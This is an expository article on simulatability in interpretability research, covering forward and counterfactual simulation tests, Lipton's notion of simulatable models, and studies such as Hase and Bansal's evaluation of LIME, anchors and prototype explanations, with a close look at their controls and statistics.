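# Simulatability: judging explanations of AI models by whether people can predict the model

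## What does it mean to predict a model from its explanation?

Simulatability is the degree to which someone can correctly predict a machine-learning model's outputs, either from the model itself or from explanations of it. The term is used in interpretability research, a field of computer science that tries to make such models understandable to people. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output. Measuring simulatability is a way to check whether people learned anything about the model from an explanation. The researcher shows someone the explanation, asks them to predict the model's output, and counts the correct answers.

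Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, to mark loan applications "approve" or "refuse". One applicant earns $30,000 a year and owes $12,000, and the classifier outputs "refuse". A separate program produces an explanation: the low income counted heavily towards refusal, and the debt counted slightly. After a loan officer reads this explanation, a researcher might show her a second applicant, who earns $55,000 and owes $20,000, and ask what the classifier will output. Or the researcher might raise the first applicant's income to $45,000, leave everything else unchanged, and ask whether the output will still be "refuse".

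The classifier is the task model, the model that someone wants to explain and predict, and the officer is the observer. She does forward simulation when she predicts the output for the second applicant, whose result she has not seen. She does counterfactual simulation when she has seen the first applicant's original application and result and predicts the output if that applicant's income were higher. The altered application is an edited input. Her simulation accuracy is the share of the classifier's outputs that she predicts correctly.

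In both tasks, a prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's decision, even when the classifier refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Experimenters take care to make this clear to participants. For example, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, presented a language model to participants as a "robot" and told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own.

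### Where the two tasks came from

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described both tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by eye. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then looked for the best model within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use. At one end, for example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, which is convincing but expensive. At the other end, no people take part, and the researcher measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features the model uses. In between, lay people do simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one, such as simulation.

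They gave three examples of such simplified tasks. In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, people get an explanation, an input and an output, and must say how to change the input so that the model gives a different, desired output. They wanted the test to depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model's prediction was correct and whether the explanation was the model itself or something a researcher computed afterwards. Later authors described both simulation tasks as tests of simulatability, a word Zachary Lipton had used in 2016 for models that a person can work through by hand.

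In the 2017 version of the counterfactual task, the loan officer would have to come up with her own edit ("raise the income to $50,000"), and the experimenter would run the classifier on it to see if she was right. In later studies, the experimenter makes the edit and the observer predicts the result. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Their participants read a set of rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien, saw a recommendation and one change to the alien's circumstances, and said whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change. (The study used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.) But the experimenters had written the rules by hand to resemble the products of machine learning, so participants weren't predicting a trained model. Hase and Bansal (2020),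 in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, believed that they were the first to measure counterfactual simulatability for machine-learning models. They said they switched to ready-made edits because this scales better than collecting creative answers from participants.

This convenience makes it easier to answer correctly by guessing. An officer who can name the edit that turns a refusal into an approval must know roughly where the classifier's threshold lies, but one who only has to say whether $45,000 is enough doesn't need to. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that the output stayed the same half the time, which gives a blind guess a 50% chance of being right. Researchers also still use the term "counterfactual" a little loosely. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) has a counterfactual task in which the correct answer is whether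 the feature in question truly affects the output, which is closer to the aliens example than to predicting the output.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the current version in compact notation. Let M be the task model, x the original input, y = M(x) its output, e an explanation of y, and x′ the edited input. The observer P predicts twice:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

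The correct answer in both rounds is M(x′), and the second round adds only the explanation e. Simulation gain is the accuracy in the second round minus the accuracy in the first. Forward simulation needs more care because an explanation of the input being tested may contain the answer, and experimenters have had to control for this.

### Why measure by prediction

The measure assumes that someone who understands why a model gives its outputs should be able to predict what it will output next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' records differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers, so age must have made the difference. An explanation of the first answer helps a reader predict the second if it mentions the influence of age, but not if it focuses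 on chest pain and leaves age out.

A failed prediction can show that an explanation is misleading. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has given the reader a false picture of the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue that people can hardly claim to understand a model if they are often wrong when they think they know what it will do. They therefore measure how often people are correct when they feel confident enough to predict.

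Researchers could instead ask people how good or helpful an explanation is. That is cheaper, but no fact about the model can show that a rating of 6 out of 7 is right or wrong. Hase and Bansal collected both ratings and predictions from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". If ratings tracked usefulness, students should have predicted better after explanations they rated highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in expected accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews (a 95% interval), and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records. Hase and Bansal caution that this does not prove there is no link, and the study had too few students to do so. Still, high ratings alone are weak grounds for claiming that an explanation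 helped.

People can predict a model well without understanding it. A loan officer with twenty years of experience may predict refusals well because she knows borrowers, and learn nothing from the explanation. Measuring simulatability also requires predictions that an experimenter can score. This is easy for a classifier with two outputs, but *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* points out that a news article has many possible summaries, and no explanation will let a reader pinpoint the one a model will write. This is probably one reason so many of the experiments use yes-or-no questions.

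### What the observer gets to read

Explanations in this literature take quite different forms, and an observer has to do different work with each. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which gives each feature of an input a weight for or against the output. If a model classifies a patient as having flu, sneezing and headache might get positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one. To find the weights, LIME makes many altered copies of the input x, records the task model f's output for each, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, to those outputs, with copies closer to x counting more. It looks for the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood πₓ of x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The weights hold only in that neighbourhood,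 and the observer has to judge how far it extends.

Anchors, which the same researchers proposed two years later, are if-then rules meant to remove that doubt. A rule counts as an anchor if the model gives the same output with high probability (they set 95%) across random variations of the input that satisfy the rule. One of their anchors for a model of loan defaults is, in effect, that the model predicts a bad loan if the applicant's FICO score, an American credit rating, is 649 or lower. An observer can apply this rule to a new applicant without arithmetic, but it gives no guidance for an applicant with a score of 700.

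A saliency map is an overlay on an image. The version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) highlights the areas that distinguish the class in question, and researchers have adapted the idea to text by shading words. A prototype model compares a new input with stored cases, gives it the class of the nearest one, and shows that case to the observer as the explanation. Hase and Bansal's prototype model for film reviews classed a grudging review ("has a funny moment or two") as positive and showed as its prototype a review that called another film acceptable though not great. Concept explanations describe a model's behaviour through ideas people already have, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra, instead of through single pixels. Been Kim and colleagues published one such method, TCAV, in 2018.

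Free-text rationales are ordinary sentences that give a reason for a model's output. A separate component trained on human-written explanations can write them, or a language model can write its own, which are called self-explanations. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is a chain of thought, and a justification it writes afterwards is a post hoc explanation. The order matters in principle because a chain of thought is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, while a post hoc explanation comes too late to influence it.

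### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be convincing whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

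An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This explanation is highly plausible because it is coherent and its facts are correct. Anyone who took it as the reason for the answer would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, GPT-4 answered "no". The stated reason was at best an incomplete account of what produced the first answer. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. The paper's example is a model's raw weights, the numbers that fix everything it computes. They are perfectly faithful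 by definition, but no person could predict anything from them.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation dangerous when it is plausible but not faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. On this view, people's judgments of an explanation measure its plausibility.

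Yet Jacovi and Goldberg also list forward simulation among the field's existing tests of faithfulness, on the principle that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. The two positions are partly compatible. A simulation test scores the observer's prediction against the model's actual output, so the observer does not grade the explanation. But the observer still has expectations about what counts as a reason. A loan officer will probably take in an explanation that cites low income more readily than one that cites the applicant's postcode, even if the postcode determined the classifier's output.

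## When can a person work out a model's output by hand?

An observer can sometimes predict a model's output without a separate explanation. If the bank's classifier were a short list of rules, the loan officer could apply them to an applicant and work out the output herself. She would be reading the model itself, so there would be no explanation whose faithfulness needed checking. In this older sense, simulatability is a property of the model.

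*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) responds to papers that called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton's strictest test of a transparent model is whether a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the person should be able to work through every calculation that leads to the output in "reasonable" time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity covers only several orders of magnitude.

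On Lipton's test, whether a model is interpretable depends on its size as well as its type. A person cannot take in a linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Researchers nonetheless commonly count linear models, rule lists and decision trees as interpretable and neural networks as uninterpretable.

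Lipton separates simulatability from two other kinds of transparency, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a single solution, and Lipton notes that there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

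A model can be decomposable even if nobody could simulate it. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia using 46 features. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for pairs of features. Researchers who looked at the individual parts found, without having to compute a whole prediction, that the model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The hospitals had treated asthma patients aggressively, and the model had learned from the good results.

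A person can multiply an unnamed "feature 3" by 0.2 without knowing what it measures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, nevertheless treats every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. That makes sense if simulating a model includes reasoning about what it does, but not if it only means getting the right number.

Murdoch and colleagues require that the intended audience be able to simulate the model's entire decision-making process in their heads, and reason about it, for any input. They call this a very strong constraint, which a model can generally meet only if it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Their example is a list of seven if-then statements that gives the risk of a stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Other researchers had learned the list from the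 records of 12,586 patients. A patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body has a risk of 58.9%, and the reader can stop at the first line. A 72-year-old with none of the listed conditions matches only the last line, which gives a risk of 8.7%. The list was about as accurate as competing models, but few problems are likely to be simple enough for a list this short to work as well.

### Counting the calculations

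A decision tree puts a yes-or-no question about the input at each branching point and follows the answers down to an output. If the tree is four levels deep, the observer makes at most four comparisons. A linear model with eight features takes eight multiplications and a sum. In a neural network, the input passes through layers of units, and each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. A fully connected network with 14 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units each and one output therefore takes

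14 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 1 = 3,250 multiplications.

At ten seconds each, these would take an observer about nine hours, before any additions. And this is a very small network.

A decision tree can be very large even when computing one of its outputs takes little work. A full tree with 20 levels of questions has more than a million (2²⁰) end points, but computing one applicant's result takes only 20 questions. The loan officer could do that in a few minutes and still not know whom the tree refuses in general. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation for a single output. Researchers who want both can limit the tree's depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does for its standard decision trees.

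Counts like these don't show how often people get the answer right. Lipton didn't propose an experiment, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability in his sense. Researchers have had to choose their own tasks and scores, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Trees, linear models and small networks

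Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked with three models: a decision tree, a neural network with three units in a hidden layer, and a logistic regression, a linear model that converts its sum into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if this is at least 0.5. The researchers trained the models on invented data with two to five features, which they labelled with letters so that participants could not rely on knowledge of a subject.

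Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet of multiplications and sums, and they could type the final formula into a search engine. Participants then saw the same input with one value slightly changed and had to give the new output. Their earlier calculations were still on the screen, but there were no blanks for redoing them. This second question is counterfactual simulation, except that people work from the model itself instead of an explanation. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the change altered the output half the time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on either question.

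| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the edited input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did clearly better with decision trees than with logistic regression or the neural network. On the original input, their scores for those last two models did not differ significantly, which Slack and colleagues attribute to the similar worksheets. On the edited input, their answers about the neural network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

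Slack and colleagues conclude that people can simulate all three types of model on the original input, because all three scores are significantly above 50%. That is a low bar, because a group would score 60% if one person in five worked out the network's output correctly and the other four guessed. Similarly, we would expect a score of 77% if 54% of people followed the tree correctly and the rest guessed. The models were also very small, and the participants had at least a high school education and step-by-step instructions.

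The study also tested a measure that could apply to any type of model: the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. For one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32. Participants took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend within the other two types, possibly because the counts for those types covered a narrower range. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and some took more than 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. But they had no trees or logistic regressions of comparable size, so they could not tell whether the problem was the number of operations or the networks themselves. The study also did not make the comparison needed to test Lipton's claim that a compact network can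 be easier than a large tree.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

A model can be hard to follow for reasons other than its length. Lage and colleagues had participants apply rules about aliens' food and medicine, keeping the format fixed and varying three kinds of complexity. In one experiment, the rules ran to 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion. In another, they contained 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, each a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. Some participants saw each concept named and defined on a separate line, while others saw its conditions written out every time. In the third experiment, each condition appeared between 2 and 5 times. The researchers ran all three experiments once with food and once with medicine.

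They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. The remaining participants could already do the task reasonably well, so their accuracy is probably higher than the whole group's would have been.

New concepts slowed people down most, each adding about six seconds to the time for a correct answer, while each extra line added about one second. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicine, but the effect of extra lines was significant for only one of them. Repeating conditions had no significant effect on time. To the researchers' surprise, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in place than when they gave it a name, perhaps because readers had to look back at the line that defined a named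 concept. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported that added lines increased response time most, so the order of these effects may depend on details of the study design.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder rules. They would expect more mistakes under a time limit. This explanation seems plausible, and it means their result does not conflict with Slack and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell on larger trees. It also means that an experiment that records only accuracy can miss much of the difficulty of working through a complicated model.

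The type of question did affect accuracy. People made significantly more mistakes when they had to say whether a change to the alien's circumstances would change its satisfaction than when they had to use the rules to make a recommendation. They were generally slower too. They probably had to work through the rules before considering the change.

### Does it help to see the weights?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models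 gave the same rounded price, except for one unusual apartment, so the groups differed mainly in what they saw of the model.

The two-feature model is easy to work out by hand. It adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the model predicts $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. A control group had no model. The others guessed what price the model would give each apartment, saw the model's price, and then gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. The researchers measured simulation error as |m − uₘ|, where m is the model's price and uₘ is the participant's guess at it. This measure suits a model that outputs a number, because counting right answers would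 treat a near miss as a failure.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had predicted. An unplanned analysis showed that people who saw all eight weights had the highest error, higher even than people who saw no weights and had to rely on the examples. The screen showed all the information needed for an exact answer, and eight multiplications are manageable with a calculator, but evidently many people did not do them. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median gave the same results. So people can predict a model badly even when they can see all of it and it passes a generous version of Lipton's test.

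Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, the model's prices were on average closer to the actual prices than participants' own estimates were, so participants would have gained by copying the model. But people who saw a two-feature model with its weights followed the model's prices no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights.

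The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000, corrected the price less than people who could not see any weights. The same happened in the second experiment. For a less odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved away from the model's price.

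Two explanations seemed likely. The numbers on the screen might have distracted people from the odd layout, or people who could simulate the model well might have stayed near its excessive price because they had just written it down as their guess of the model's output. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's price. Visible weights still made people worse at correcting the mistakes, so the second explanation cannot account for the whole effect. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant, which fits the idea that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

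These results come from lay people and one linear model in one housing market, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that the results might differ with professionals or other models. They also point out that they used the visible weights themselves to see that the model put too much value on bathrooms, then designed the odd apartments to exploit this flaw. Someone looking for a model's weaknesses may well benefit from seeing its weights, even if someone pricing one apartment after another does not.

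Results from a different task also give a reason not to treat ease of simulation as a general measure of usefulness. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two models and found no evidence that the number of features affected how well they chose. The estimated effect was close to zero.

### Predicting a model that is too large to compute

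Suppose the bank uses the network that takes 3,250 multiplications. The loan officer will never work out an output by hand, so the network is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, and no explanation can change that. But if the network refuses nearly every applicant with a credit score below 600 and approves nearly every applicant above 700, she can predict most of its outputs once she is told this. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, the network may be largely simulatable, though her accuracy will depend on how many applicants fall between 600 and 700.

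This sense matters for most of the methods that explain large models. Hase and Bansal, for instance, found that LIME's feature weights helped people predict the outputs of a tabular-data classifier in both forward and counterfactual simulation. Lipton puts such methods in a separate category, post hoc interpretability, and sees an advantage in them because the bank can keep its most accurate model and explain it afterwards, instead of choosing one small enough to read. Reading the model itself is safer, though, because an officer who computes an output from the model's own rules can only go wrong by misapplying them. If she relies on a one-sentence summary, she can apply it perfectly and still be wrong about every applicant for whom the summary does not match the network.

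## How can a test show that the explanation did the work?

Suppose the loan officer reads a short summary of how the bank's network decides, predicts its output for 100 applicants and gets 83 right. Her score alone doesn't show whether the summary helped, because she might have done as well without it. In 2020, Hase and Bansal argued that no earlier simulation test had isolated the effect of the explanations. Their experiment combined four controls, each of which rules out a way to score well without learning from the explanations.

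### Other reasons for a high score

The explanation may contain the answer. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward task, the observer sees an explanation for the same input whose output they have to predict, which makes the task trivial with many methods. One of the film reviews in Hase and Bansal's study begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". LIME gave "cynical" a weight of −0.18 and "best" a weight of 0.10. Added to the weights of three other words and a baseline of 0.54, these gave a total of 0.41 on a scale where 1 is fully positive. The participant saw this total and needed only to notice that it was below 0.5 to know that the classifier had output "negative".

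Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones used in the explanations. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and testing. *InterroLang* (2023), which evaluated a system that explains language-processing models through dialogue, also had participants guess the output for the same input that the explanations described. *ConSim* (2025), in which a language model makes the predictions, uses separate inputs for explanation and testing.

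An observer can also score well because she knows the right answer and the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal's tabular classifier uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and it was correct for 83.49% of the people in its test data. A participant who knew everyone's income and always gave the true answer would match the classifier about 83% of the time on a random sample, with or without an explanation. An explanation could then raise her score by at most 17 percentage points. The same problem arises with the film-review classifier, which was correct 80.93% of the time.

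To correct for this, Hase and Bansal balanced the test items, choosing equal numbers of correct "yes" outputs, wrong "yes" outputs, correct "no" outputs and wrong "no" outputs, or eight of each in a set of 32. Someone who always gives the true answer then scores 50%, because they match the classifier only on the 16 items it got right. Always answering "yes" also scores 50%. Participants knew about the balancing, and a screening test checked that they had understood it. However, half of the items are the classifier's mistakes, compared with about one in six in a natural sample, so the scores don't estimate how well people would predict the classifier in ordinary use.

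People also learn to predict a model from seeing its decisions. If the loan officer looks through 16 past decisions with explanations and then predicts 75% of new ones correctly, the decisions alone might have been enough. She could have noticed, without reading the explanations, that the network refused everyone with a low income. Hase and Bansal therefore measured how well participants predicted the model after seeing the same examples without explanations. They say that no previous evaluation had included this baseline.

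Finally, a test may let observers skip the hard items. An officer who knows only the anchor for low credit scores could answer only for the applicants it covers and be right nearly every time. In the Anchors study, Ribeiro and colleagues let people answer "I don't know". Participants who had seen one anchor answered only 43.1% of the census records, with 100% accuracy on those. If they had guessed on the rest and been right half the time, they would have scored about 72% overall. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every item so that very narrow explanations would have no advantage. The slides for their conference talk mention penalising skipped items as an alternative.

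### The forward and counterfactual tests

The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. Three were anchors, prototypes and LIME's weights. The fourth, which Hase and Bansal call the decision boundary method, shows how to change an input until the output flips. It samples 10,000 altered copies of the input, keeps those for which the classifier gives the other output, and picks the one with the fewest edits. The participant sees the edits one at a time, and after each edit a number shows how strongly the classifier favours one class over the other. The fifth, the composite method, shows the other four together on one screen.

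With two classifiers, this made ten conditions. Hase and Bansal assigned students to them at random, tested them in person, and paid them $15 an hour. Of the 32 students, they dropped two who did badly on the screening test and one who finished far too quickly. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second dataset and method, which gave 39 tests in all.

The forward test had four phases:

1. The student studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
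2. The examples went away, and the student predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time there was.
3. The student went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The examples went away again, and the student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs as in phase 2.

For the loan officer, this would mean studying 16 past applicants, predicting the network's decisions on 32 others, reading explanations of its decisions on the first 16, and then predicting the 32 again. She would see no explanations for the 32.

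The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, the student saw an input, its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the classifier's output for the edited version. There were again 16 or 32 of these questions. The second round repeated them and added an explanation of the classifier's output on each original input. An explanation that reveals the original output doesn't compromise this test, because the student already has that output in both rounds. A student who always repeated it as the prediction would score 50%, since half of the edits left the output unchanged.

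Both tests measure the simulation gain, which is accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. Hase and Bansal call this "Change". A student who gets 20 of 32 right before the explanations and 24 of 32 after them has a gain of 12.5 percentage points. She might have corrected six wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong ones. The gain can therefore be zero even when the explanations helped her on some items, if they misled her on as many others.

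Hase and Bansal write that any improvement between rounds is due only to the explanations. This seems a little too strong. The explained round always comes second, after another look at the same examples or questions, and some people may do better on a second attempt even without explanations. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), a review of how researchers run human evaluations, lists practice, carryover from one task to the next, and fatigue as order effects that can bias results. Varying the order between participants is a common remedy, but it would not work here because someone who has read an explanation can't forget it before the unexplained round. A control group that answered both rounds without explanations would show how much people improve on a second attempt alone, but the study did not include one. The same doubt applies to later studies with this design, such as the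 one by Hong and Roth, whose participants also saw the explanations second.

### What the explanations added

Hase and Bansal analysed the students' 2,166 responses twice, once by dataset and once by type of test. The table gives the gain in percentage points for each method, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
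|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
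| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant at the .05 level. LIME raised accuracy on census records from 70.74% to 81.99% (p = .014), and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test from 63.13% to 72.66% (p = .032).

The first row shows that students scored well above 50% before they read any explanations, even though the balancing meant that knowing the true answer didn't help them. They had probably learned something from the examples, or could guess which reviews a program would misread. On film reviews, the composite method had the best average after explanations, 66.47%. Without a baseline, a researcher might have credited the explanations with all 16 points above chance, when students were already nearly 13 points above chance before reading them.

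The composite method, which showed all four kinds of explanation together, brought no clear improvement on either dataset, although Hase and Bansal had expected the four to complement each other. On census records, students gave it an average rating of 5.10 out of 7, second only to LIME's 5.36, but it raised their prediction accuracy by just 0.33 percentage points. Prototypes had the lowest average rating on the same records, 4.20, although they did best in the counterfactual test. These results fit the weak link between ratings and correct predictions that Hase and Bansal found when they compared individual answers.

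The table also gives a rough idea of how much the fixed order could matter. In the forward test the five gains average about 0.2 points, so either a second attempt helped very little or fatigue cancelled out the benefit. In the counterfactual test all five gains are positive and average about 6 points. This may be because explanations help more when people can read them next to the question, or because people do better when they see the question again, but the study can't separate these two effects.

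### Two results out of twenty

The table reports twenty comparisons. If none of the explanations had any effect, a threshold of .05 would produce one false positive on average, and the chance of two or more would be about 26% if the tests were independent. That figure is only a rough guide, because the last two columns contain the same responses as the first two, sorted differently, so the tests are not independent. Even so, two significant results out of twenty are weak evidence that the explanations had an effect.

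Researchers who run many tests often lower the significance threshold to allow for chance findings. Hase and Bansal report no such correction in the main text or the appendix. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides .05 by the number of tests. For twenty tests, this gives a threshold of .0025, and neither LIME's result on census records nor the prototypes' result comes close to meeting it. That threshold is too strict for tests that overlap so much. Counting only the five methods within one column gives a threshold of .01, which LIME's result narrowly misses and the prototypes' result clearly misses.

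Hase and Bansal did check another possible cause, regression to the mean. A group that does badly in the first round by chance will tend to improve in the second without any help, which could make a useless explanation look effective. But the highest gain in each column came from a group that had started above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it. Hase and Bansal also used a statistical model that pulled unusually low starting scores towards the average.

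The small number of people in each condition is a bigger worry. Hase and Bansal collected at least three full tests per condition, then assigned everyone else to the composite conditions. A full test had at most 64 questions, so the 179 responses for LIME on census records came from at least three students and probably not many more. Hase and Bansal calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, redrawing students and questions at random many times and recording how much the gain varied. This is a sensible way to account for similarities among one student's answers, but with only three or four students to redraw, it will tend to understate how much the next student might differ.

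LIME's result on census records is more believable than the prototypes' result. Its gain is more than twice that of any other method on the same records, and a list of weights for age, education and hours worked is easy to apply to another person's record. The prototypes' gain stands out less because every method improved in the counterfactual test. Even if we take the intervals at face value, they run from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from 1 to 18 for prototypes, so the true gains could be large or very small.

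Because the intervals are so wide, the other eighteen results do not show that the methods failed. The composite method's gain on film reviews could be anywhere from −7 to +15 points. Hase and Bansal say that some of these methods may help but that their estimates are too imprecise to show it. An experimenter can calculate in advance how many people are needed to detect a gain of a given size, and this study was evidently too small to detect gains of around 5 points.

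### When an explanation does not cover the edit

Hase and Bansal also looked at individual questions to see what a reader could have learned from the explanations. In one question, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The classifier labeled it positive, and also labeled the edited version positive: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Students given LIME or prototype explanations predicted the label of the edited version correctly in three of six answers before seeing the explanations and five of six after.

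LIME's baseline and its weights for "funny" and "moment" added up to 1.04, and the largest negative weight was −0.23, for "sucks". The edit keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with "bothers", which has a similar meaning. Even if "bothers" had twice the weight of "sucks", the total would still be about 0.58, ignoring any smaller weights. The prototype explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the review resemble the stored one, and the edit keeps both. So both explanations covered the parts of the sentence that mattered, and the reader could see that the edit had not changed them.

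In the other example, the classifier called this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it called negative. After reading the explanations, students got 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on its score from the first round.

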